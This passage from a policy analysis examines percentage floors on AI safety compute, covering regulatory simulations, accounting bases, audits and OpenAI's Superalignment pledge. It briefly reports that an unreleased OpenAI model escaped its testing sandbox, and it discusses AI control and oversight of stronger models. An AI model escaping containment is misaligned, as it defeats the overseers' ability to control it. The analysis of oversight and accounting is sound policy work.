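A legislature must act before it knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tests how much this ignorance worsens outcomes, using 13 versions of the technology. In some, safety research is much less productive than in the baseline. In others, its lessons lose half their value by the end of the takeoff, or danger continues afterward. The regulator must choose one constant division of compute for all 13. Gan compares the result in each version with the result of the constant division the regulator would have chosen had it known which version it faced.

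In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the loss is never more than 0.28 percentage points. How much customers give up doesn't depend on how well safety research works, so the regulator knows in advance which safety shares fit the budget, and nearly the same share is best in every version. With the 11.5% budget and chips that customers can fully use, that share is 14.5%, with no cut to capability research.

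Choosing a fixed percentage without knowing the technology loses little, but Gan measures that loss only against other constant shares. Never changing the percentage loses much more, since front-loading was worth 6.7 points even when the technology was known.

The other three versions include dual-use research, in which each unit of safety compute also advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. The loss from choosing in ignorance then reaches 5.9 points. The floor still reduces risk almost as much with dual-use research. The 14.5% share lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58.7%, compared with 58.1% when safety work has no effect on capability. Under the model's equation, the larger safety program speeds up capability research by less than 2% at any given stage.

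Most of the 5.9 points is a missed opportunity to require more safety research. Dual-use work burdens customers less because it brings them better models sooner, so a regulator that knew this could have required more safety research within the same budget. In this model, dual-use research is a reason for a higher floor.

That conclusion depends on dual-use work producing as much safety knowledge as other safety work. In the model, the company follows the rule without a manager choosing projects. Gan's result therefore removes one objection to counting dual-use research but does not address the more serious one, that a company with a quota will choose profitable projects over projects that reduce risk.

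### Where a constant share gains time

The AI Futures Project modeled a stricter rule that takes effect when AI fully automates coding. Companies must reserve at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which they must publish. That leaves 5% for capability research, and the group assumes that spillover from the safety work adds the equivalent of another 5%. Capability research then proceeds as though it had a tenth of the company's compute. In Gan's equations, cutting capability research's share from half to a tenth delays the end of the takeoff by about ten months.

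Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough. They think the year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should use it to put a more durable policy in place.

The AI Futures Project itself has doubts about constant percentages. It argues that most of the time they gain comes while models are still fairly weak, when extra time matters least. Near the end of the takeoff, moving too fast is more dangerous, and more capable AIs can help with safety research. A limit on assessed risk would instead slow companies down during that later period.

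*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same basic model, supports the claim about when the added time occurs. One of its rules gives 25% of compute to safety, about 8% to capability research and the rest to customers, which lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. By the paper's formula, the company reaches the halfway point in capability 11 months late, so less than one month of the added time falls in the upper half, where three-quarters of the danger is.

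Yet the rule reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 16%. A weak model adds little danger while the company waits, and the company learns things that make later models safer. The disagreement therefore depends on how well early lessons apply to stronger models and how much stronger models improve safety research. Gan tests both by varying the date of a 12-month pause in capability research, with the freed compute going to safety.

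| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall if started at once | Fall if started at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

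Waiting helps noticeably only when productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, and even then an immediate pause achieves most of the benefit. This is a substantial reason not to dismiss constant shares. But the model is not neutral between acting early and waiting. The AI Futures Project expected a reduction to 40% from limits that respond to risk, and Gan credits that reduction to a pause at the beginning. A version that credited it to a slowdown near the end might favor waiting. Better evidence would come from testing whether safety methods developed on today's models still work on much stronger ones.

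### A fixed share compared with a risk ceiling

A rule that fixes compute shares also fixes when each capability arrives, but the risk depends on how well safety research works. A ceiling limits monthly risk but leaves the timing uncertain, since the company must slow down for as long as it takes to stay under the limit. Gan compares the two approaches under ten versions of the safety technology, adjusting the danger in each so that full speed always carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. The table shows the change from 75%, in percentage points, for five of the versions.

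| Safety technology | 25% safety share and a 12-month slowdown | 25% safety share, taken only from customers | Monthly risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −58.6 | −29.1 | −10.5 |
| A quarter as productive | −15.3 | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Productivity triples | −63.2 | −35.9 | −65.0 |
| Half of knowledge carries over | −47.2 | −21.3 | +1.9 |
| A fifth of safety compute advances capability | −58.6 | −27.7 | +23.9 |

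The safety share lowers risk in every version, but the ceiling can raise it because the simulated company carries on as usual until it nears the ceiling, then slows down and spends many months with dangerous models. The ceiling allows a hazard of about 4.9% a month across three companies, which over 30 months gives a 77% probability of catastrophe.

A company could meet the same ceiling far more safely. In another of Gan's schedules, it spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows the normal development path while still giving all spare compute to safety. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 2%, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. With only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, the probability is 8%. A ceiling on monthly risk therefore doesn't ensure that a company does the early safety work that makes the most difference in this model.

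A ceiling can also be impossible to meet in the time allowed. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit permits, so the company must halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety, so the total is at least about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can satisfy both the ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay.

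The ceiling's worst results, however, are sensitive to the simulation's assumptions. If the danger of each model stays fixed when safety research becomes half as productive, the probability of catastrophe is 93.5% at full speed and 88.1% with the ceiling. If safety research achieves nothing, the compute floor with the 12-month slowdown raises the probability by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with dangerous models. Taking the safety compute only from customers would leave the risk unchanged in that case.

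### Rival companies

Gan's two papers model the regulation of a single company and represent pressure from its rivals as a limit on delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI. Safety advances at a fixed rate that neither company controls, and the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits grows as the best model gets further ahead of safety. Both companies race when that risk is low, but they can restrain themselves without a regulator when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

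Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but companies may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can. The model contains no floor, but it suggests that a floor that speeds up safety progress for everyone could also make companies more willing to slow down, a benefit that Gan's model leaves out. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide a new AI model for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

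In another race model, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, companies choose once between speed and safety. Gan points out that nothing in the model corresponds to compute for customers, so it can't show what happens when a floor takes compute from customers instead of from capability research.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that doesn't know how a company learns about a technology's dangers or how much risk the company will accept. They find that a speed limit that adapts as information arrives performs reliably without this knowledge, and that it is the only such rule the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The limit applies to the technology itself, so the result supports adjustable caps on capability more directly than adjustable floors on safety effort.

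## Company accounts: what counts as safety compute and what it is a share of

Gan assumed that the company in the simulations starts by giving safety research 5% of its compute. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate, based on its own records, that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development (R&D) compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two percentages have different bases, since Gan's 5% is a share of all compute. If R&D took half of Anthropic's compute that week, its 6% would be 3% of the total.

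Gan estimated that 73% or more of Anthropic's compute spending didn't go to paying customers. If all of that 73% was research, safety took roughly 4.4% of all compute. Some of it had other uses, so safety's share was probably lower.

### What Anthropic's 6% measures

Anthropic released the estimate with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the share of the company's research that AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic's stated reason for including compute is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic discussed reserving some compute for safety work and limiting the share that AI research agents may use, so it evidently had rules like a percentage floor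 in mind.

The estimate is Anthropic's own and covers a single week. A week with a large training run might look quite different. Anthropic said it planned to embed outside evaluators to monitor such metrics, and that it expected the numbers to shift if AI companies agreed to slow down together.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic added a warning that the compute share doesn't directly show how much effort goes into safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. This point suits a company with a low share, but it is correct. Suppose staff account for a fifth of a company's research costs and compute for the rest, and a fifth of the staff work on safety. If safety gets 6% of the compute, it receives 8.8% of research spending.

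Both numbers are far below the one-third that scientists called for in 2023. If the other 94% of Anthropic's research compute went to capability research, the company could reach one-third by shifting compute from capability to safety research, which would give safety about five and a half times as much as before. If it took the extra compute from elsewhere and didn't cut capability research, safety would need almost eight times as much as before.

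### One allocation, several percentages

The example company in Dean and Larsen's proposal uses 4% of all its compute, or about 6% of its research compute, for research without significant capability effects. It could report several other percentages as its safety share without changing anyone's work. Its disclosure also lists 64% for capability research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that screen for misuse, and 7% for idle chips. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but Dean and Larsen count it as capability work because the company later trains on the results.

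The table treats the 4% of research without significant capability effects as safety research. In the two research rows, counting the classifiers as safety also adds them to the base.

| Base | Size of base | Safety research only | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute, plus models hosted by cloud companies | 125 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| All compute | 100 | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| All compute except idle chips | 93 | 4.3% | 8.6% |
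| Research, plus customer traffic used for training | 70 | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| Research | 68 | 5.9% | 11.1% |

With the classifiers counted, the company would pass a 5% floor on every base in the table.

The top row reflects uncertainty about which chips belong to a developer. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers. OpenAI gets part of the revenue but doesn't control the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that including such chips could raise OpenAI's compute by about 25%, and at most by 50%. Leaving them out encourages the move to cloud providers described earlier, but including them bases part of the developer's safety requirement on chips it can't reassign.

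The difficulty is larger for a company like Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and guesses that slightly under half of its operating compute served Google DeepMind, its frontier AI division. Much of the rest went to outside cloud customers and content recommendation systems. A 5% floor on everything Google owns would require the equivalent of 250,000 H100s for safety, while the same floor on DeepMind's share would require less than half of that. OpenAI has no such gap between the parent company and the AI developer, so the same definition could affect two close rivals very differently.

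Dean and Larsen's idle category includes spares, chips that are down, and new racks that haven't started work. Exempting these makes sense, because a company gets nothing from a rack it hasn't switched on. But an exemption also gives the company a reason to report busy chips as idle, so an inspector would have to check the idle category as carefully as the others.

Classifiers are safety effort because they make serious harm less likely, but they are also part of serving customers, and the compute they use grows with customer traffic. When Dean and Larsen shift their example company's compute away from capability research, classifiers and research without capability effects each rise to 11% of the total. The company would meet a 20% floor if the classifiers counted, but would fall well short if they didn't. A legislature that wants more research could set a separate floor for it, since a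 company could otherwise meet its obligation mostly by screening more conversations.

### Logging the work and finding all the chips

An inspector needs records to check any of these percentages. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company isn't running hidden chips.

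Hidden chips matter more under a percentage floor than under an absolute minimum. A company that conceals 200,000 of its 1,000,000 units of research compute cuts its obligation under a 10% floor by 20,000 units. Under an absolute minimum, it gains nothing by hiding compute, and the inspector has to verify only the safety work. Lifland argues that an outcome requirement often needs compute records too, because a company could run its safeguards on the chips that auditors watch and switch them off elsewhere.

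Dean and Larsen describe a database in which each company would record every workload, including its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research would also include the code and datasets. Entries for models serving customers would include the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), whether the company later trained on the output, and the transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one.

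Research entries also record which agent started a job and which further jobs and agents that job started. An auditor who finds a training run labeled as a safety experiment can trace it back to the agent that launched it and compare the run's code with its label.

### Converting chips to a common unit

A company may run several generations of Nvidia chips alongside Google's and Amazon's own designs. Epoch AI converts between them using peak speed, the maximum operations per second listed in the manufacturer's specifications, and cautions that actual performance may vary. An experiment's speed also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data.

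Suppose a company has 200,000 hours on old chips and 200,000 on new ones, and gives safety research 70,000 of the old hours. By raw hours, safety gets 17.5%. If the new chip is 2.5 times as fast as the old one, according to its specifications, the total is 700,000 old-chip hours and safety gets 10%. If the new chip is actually four times as fast on the company's research, the total is 1,000,000 and safety gets 7%. A conversion rate that undervalues new chips therefore overstates safety's share at a company that gives its safety researchers old ones. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their rates, which would at least expose a company that changes them when it is about to miss a target.

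Using electricity or money instead of speed doesn't solve the problem. An internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic's data center capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have expanded late in the year, which would explain part of the difference. Still, Anthropic's floor would have been much lower relative to OpenAI's if floors were indexed to spending rather than power.

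### Deciding what counts as capability research

After converting the hours, the company has to sort them, which Dean and Larsen would do with AI classifiers and human reviewers. Westover and Sheffield offer a fuller definition of "capabilities activities", designed for a cap. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They also want restrictions on these activities to substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel their work to escape them.

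Westover and Sheffield use a definition that lets companies exclude several kinds of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They don't expect the resulting category to predict whether a given project will improve a model, because they consider the boundary too fuzzy. They would consider dropping one or both of these exclusions if judging them proves too hard.

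They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This works for a cap, since a misclassified project that small can't use up much of the allowance, but it works badly for a floor, because some of the best safety work may be small. In the safety project where Anthropic's models outperformed two human researchers, the agents used roughly $18,000 of compute, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would buy 6,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's chips, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, could supply that in about 13 seconds.

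The same project is hard to classify. The agents were studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This question is central to safety because a good answer would help people control models whose work they can't fully check. It would also help a company train stronger models without expert feedback. Dean and Larsen's rule would class the project as capability research if it had any such effect. That mistake is tolerable under a cap, but under a floor it discourages a company from working on one of the problems the floor is meant to solve.

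Tests for dangerous abilities are also hard to classify because a team can use the scores to decide what to train next, even though running a test doesn't change the model. Whether the test was safety work then depends on what the company did afterward, which an auditor can't tell from that week's log.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) suggest a purpose test for laws that apply once the cost or compute behind a model passes a threshold. Developers could leave work out of the total if it is done only to reduce risks to society and doesn't also improve capability. Examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data and training a model to refuse criminal requests. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemized report that an auditor can check.

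The word "only" makes this test strict. If a company has 100,000 units of research that reduces risk, and 60,000 of them also improve the product, the remaining 40,000 count as safety research. A one-third floor may therefore require more than its supporters realize. Gan's simulations suggest that work with both effects can reduce risk almost as well as other safety work, so excluding it is a real drawback of the strict test. Under the looser test, as described earlier, a company with a quota will pick the qualifying projects that help its products most.

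Several of the other principles carry over to floors with little change. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a model, including failed attempts and earlier models that helped train it. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model but left out the cost of the stronger model whose outputs V3 had learned from. Companies have an incentive to leave out such costs under either kind of rule, because doing so helps them stay below a threshold and also shrinks the base on which a percentage floor is calculated.

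Casper and colleagues would also track money and compute separately, because machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot of compute, while data from people is expensive and uses none. A safety floor could do the same. Counting dollars would include researchers who use little compute, and counting GPU-hours would reveal when a company pays its safety staff well but gives them too few chips.

### Disclosure, audit and the 6% error

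In Dean and Larsen's plan, a company might publish its allocation every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use.

If a tenth of the compute labeled as safety research went to capability research, the sample of 30 independent draws would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the disguised share were only 2%, the chance would fall to 45% for a single report, though it would grow over several reports. These odds assume that someone reading a project's description can tell what the project was for, which is least likely when the company has written the description to mislead.

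Dean and Larsen want companies to make these reports in filings that carry penalties for false statements. They would begin with the safety frameworks that companies file under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect a chief executive liable for the numbers to order internal checks. They also worry about abuses that don't require an outright lie, such as getting capability work done on another company's chips.

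They don't think the basic version of this process could withstand companies determined to cheat, but they argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. Whether that is accurate enough for a floor depends on whether the 6% is a share of all compute or of each category. If it is a share of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that their example company gives to safety research, and a company could pass a 5% floor while doing no safety research. A 25% floor would still guarantee about 19%. If it is a share of each category, the 4% is really between about 3.8% and 4.2%, and even a low floor is enforceable. A floor of 5% or 10% therefore requires auditors to measure the safety category precisely, whereas a cap on capability research can tolerate an error of a few percentage points.

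Auditors may also know more than they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, an independent evaluator, could report its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Records of what each experiment was for would raise the same concern, so the public would probably see a verified percentage and have to trust the auditor about the records behind it.

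Technology can't yet replace this trust. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready to deploy, though its author claims no expertise. For now, verification depends on people with access. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify how much compute serves outside customers, if the government is willing to punish violations harshly. It would still prefer auditors who can look around a company as freely as a privileged employee.

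### Counting only published work

The AI Futures Project's proposed floor would avoid most of the sorting. It counts compute as safety compute if the company publishes the work done with it or donates the compute to outside safety nonprofits. The inspector would check whether the company published the code and results, which is much easier than judging whether the research was about safety.

Publication weakens but does not remove the incentive to disguise capability research as safety work, because competitors get the results for free. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would earn $30 million if the company kept it secret, but only $6 million once competitors can copy it. Without a floor, the company would not run the published experiment for profit. But the floor obliges it to spend the $10 million on something, and a project that returns $6 million loses less than one that returns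 nothing. Any capability research that still gets counted as safety work will, once published, help every developer, including the least careful ones.

The rule also affects which safety research gets done. A company won't want to use its best models and production code in experiments if it must publish the details, so its researchers may work on smaller or older systems. Their findings may then not hold for the company's best models, where they matter most. The result of Anthropic's supervision project, for example, didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Some safety findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get a model to help build a weapon.

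As a compromise, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish all results, and all code except for approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress still became public.

The group considers another approach competitive with this one. Companies could keep their safety research private while auditors confirmed that it was safety research and estimated how much the company would gain from any capability insights in it. The government would then adjust the floor according to those gains. This would allow experiments on the newest models, but auditors would have to judge what counts as safety research, which publication was supposed to make unnecessary. They would also have to estimate the commercial value of ideas,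 which is harder.

A published experiment can also be useless. A company could meet its quota by repeating one large experiment with slightly different settings and publishing every result, or by using low-priority or outdated compute. Outside researchers could at least see how little they had gained.

### Tokens, hours and tasks

Agents complicate the accounts because their work uses compute twice, once to run the agent and again to run the experiments it starts. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

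L^0.55 × E^0.45,

where L is research labor, human or AI, and E is the compute that runs experiments. Doubling labor alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. The exponents describe AI software in general and may not fit safety research. But if safety research works in a similar way, a company could meet a floor on agent labor by assigning many agents to safety and giving them very little compute for experiments.

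Tokens are the easiest measure of agent labor to log, but a company can inflate the count by using a cheap model that writes at length, and a token from a small model may be worth much less than one from the best model. Valuing tokens at list prices corrects some of this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day by that measure in October 2026, compared with more than $600 in mid-August. But prices fall quickly, so a floor in tokens would become cheaper to meet each year, and a floor in dollars would depend on the developer's own price list.

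Agents' running hours are easier to compare with human work, but the comparison can mislead. The agents in Anthropic's supervision project ran for a total of 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour days, while the two human researchers worked perhaps 10 to 14 days between them. On that estimate, the agents worked at least seven times as long but closed about four times as much of the performance gap. Running hours also include idle time, such as a night spent waiting for a training run to finish.

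Completed tasks come closest to measuring what the work achieved, and Anthropic's index of AI-led research uses them. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, then investigated how staff and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy graded how far AI had taken over. By August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The share measured by compute was smaller. EconoTimes puts AI-driven research at about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July.

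A floor set in completed tasks would need a rule for what counts as one task, since a company could split a large job into fifty small ones. It would also push companies toward work that agents do well. OpenAI's November report gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models. The amount of code merged is also a flawed measure of output. Anthropic found that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll, the median respondent on its research teams estimated a fourfold gain, which the company also thought somewhat high.

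For a percentage floor, GPU-hours are probably the least bad unit for agent labor, because they can be added to the compute that experiments use and divided by the same base. They work only if the company logs which jobs each agent starts. Otherwise, if a safety team's agent launches a capability experiment, the company could count both the agent's and the experiment's GPU-hours as safety compute.

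## Case reports: pledged shares and the quality of the compute supplied

A company can log its GPU-hours accurately and still give its safety researchers the worst of them. Former staff describe something like this at OpenAI, which in 2023 made the best-known pledge of compute for safety. The pledge included no audit, so the evidence consists of OpenAI's statements and accounts from people who worked there.

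### The wording of OpenAI's pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem "over the next four years".

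The words "to date" fixed the base at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company's later growth added nothing to the pledge, so although it was stated as a percentage, it was closer to an absolute minimum than to a percentage floor. "Secured" is unclear, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The company gave no yearly schedule, no unit and no standard for the hardware.

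According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Suppose a company makes such a pledge when it has 100 units of compute a year. If it uses 100 units in the first year and doubles that amount each year, it will use 1,500 units over four years.

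| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original base each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original base each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |

OpenAI's wording is hard to reconcile with the reading in the last row, but people often repeated the pledge that way. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research. On that reading, the company would owe 15 times as much compute as it would if the pledge meant 5% of the original base each year.

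OpenAI limited the compute to aligning superintelligence but did not reserve it for the new team. It called the team its chief bet and expected many other teams to contribute. It described the new team's work as additional to the company's existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safer.

### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Days later, Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about six unnamed people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews. According to these sources, executives routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

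The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sources also said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share.

In a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its resources at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The New Yorker also reported that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept better hardware for profit-making work,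 which OpenAI disputed.

The 1% to 2% is a share of the company's compute, which may have grown since July 2023. If total compute had doubled, 2% of the new total would be 4% of the July 2023 total, still less than the 5% a year that the lowest even schedule would require.

OpenAI maintains that it has kept its 20% promise. NDTV reported that the company told the senators in its reply that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. OpenAI did not state in the reply how much compute safety work had received so far. Altman wrote on August 1, 2024 that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

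Both accounts could be true. People on the team knew their own budget, but not necessarily what OpenAI spent on safety elsewhere. If the company counts all of that spending, it may reach 20% of its July 2023 compute easily. But it would then be counting work on current products, which the 2023 announcement treated as separate. The deadline, four years after the announcement, isn't until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still deliver most of the compute in the last few months.

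The shortage is well supported, because people made the same complaint under their own names. Leike wrote after resigning that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI remained by that August. Some may have left for other reasons.

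The size of the shortage is less certain. The reports of refused requests and the 1% to 2% figure both come from unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people. The claim about old chips comes from a single unnamed researcher. Tech Brew's summary makes the claim stronger by dropping the researcher's "most" and putting the team's compute "on the oldest hardware".

Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI therefore got much of the benefit when it announced the pledge, while the cost would have come later, spread over its quarterly budgets. Any voluntary pledge of future effort has this weakness, and a vague schedule makes it worse because a shortfall in any single quarter doesn't count as a breach.

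### Other pledges in 2025 and 2026

No other frontier developer's pledge of a compute share is as well known, and several similar-looking figures from 2026 are not pledges. Anthropic's 6%, which EconoTimes reported, was an estimate for one week. The 25% floor that ptd proposed is a demand from outside the companies.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources toward safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. The company also said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The match with the 2023 figure is presumably a coincidence. Monitoring overhead rises and falls with the work a company monitors, and a company can incur it without doing any safety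 research.

In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its stock, rather than a share of its compute, to a new fund, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The pledge needs shareholders' approval. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the fund could receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% by which the company's valuation exceeds a set baseline, if the board agrees. The pledge's unit and index are clearer than anything in OpenAI's 2023 text. However, the fund isn't only for AI safety, and money in it doesn't give Anthropic's own safety researchers any compute.

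Companies have also retreated from promises about results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded by an outside panel of experts, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter AI policy, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the published commitments. These pledges resembled outcome requirements, so OpenAI's percentage pledge probably ran into trouble more because it was voluntary than because it was a percentage.

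### Ways to supply poor compute

A legal floor could set the schedule and the base and still let the company choose which compute hours it supplies. The accounts from OpenAI include old chips and refused requests. The other methods described here have no documented case, but they follow from the same incentive.

An accurate conversion rate makes up for an old chip's lower speed but doesn't make every experiment possible. If a cluster has too little memory to run the company's largest model, researchers using it have to study a smaller one, however many hours they get.

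The quality of compute depends on a job's priority as much as on the hardware. Companies use scheduling software to decide which jobs run when there aren't enough chips. A low-priority job waits longer, and the scheduler may stop it partway through to make room for a more urgent one. When the job restarts, it resumes from its last saved point and repeats any work done since. The log includes the hours spent on both the original and the repeated work, though the researchers benefit from that work only once.

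A company can also offer safety researchers compute while its customers are asleep. This is less of a handicap than it used to be, because AI agents can launch experiments and read the results overnight. But a long experiment has to stop when customers return, and a person who needs to make a decision halfway through may not be awake.

Safety agents may run on an older or smaller model than capability agents do, so an hour of their labor looks the same in the accounts but produces less. Late access to a new model is a different problem, because extra GPU-hours can't make up for the lost time. Suppose capability researchers get the model on the day its training ends, safety researchers get it six weeks later, and the company releases it two weeks after that. The safety team then has two weeks before release to find what is wrong with the model, instead of eight.

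Poor compute also weakens a floor's pressure on capability research. If the company meets a one-third floor with compute hours worth only 30% of their normal value to it, the floor makes capability research 15% more expensive instead of 50%.

### How 20,000 units become 11,000

The middle developer from the earlier example has 200,000 units of research compute and must provide 20,000 of them for safety work under a 10% floor. The discounts below are assumptions chosen to show how separate losses combine.

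The company counts all the compute it allocates to safety as safety effort, but other teams use 15% of the allocation while safety jobs wait. Safety jobs save their progress every three hours, and the scheduler stops them about once every ten hours. Each stop loses an hour and a half of unsaved work on average, and restarting takes another half hour, so stops waste about 20% of the running time. Half of the remaining compute runs agents on an older model that gets 60% as much done per unit of compute as the newest one.

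| | Units |
|---|---|
| Allocated to safety | 20,000 |
| Left after waiting | 17,000 |
| Left after interruptions | 13,600 |
| Left after adjusting for the older model | 10,880 |

Capability jobs also lose some time. If they lose 5%, the other 180,000 units amount to 171,000, and safety's effective share of research is 6% instead of 10%.

Counting hours only when a safety job is running removes the first loss. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would do this, since it records workloads and counts unused chips as idle. The company would then have to run 20,000 units of safety jobs, of which 12,800 would remain after the other two losses.

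The discount for the older model may be too small. If the model can't do a task at all, running it for longer doesn't help, so the loss depends on which tasks the safety team needs done.

### Equal treatment in the queue

One remedy is a parity rule, under which safety jobs wait no longer and are interrupted no more often than capability jobs of the same size. Without the size condition, a company could make the averages match by submitting thousands of tiny capability jobs at low priority.

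Strict parity can waste a lot of compute. A large training run uses many chips at once, and stopping some of them usually stops the rest. A two-hour interruption on 10,000 chips wastes 20,000 GPU-hours. A company would also want to put an urgent security fix ahead of everything else, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies, with a record of each use.

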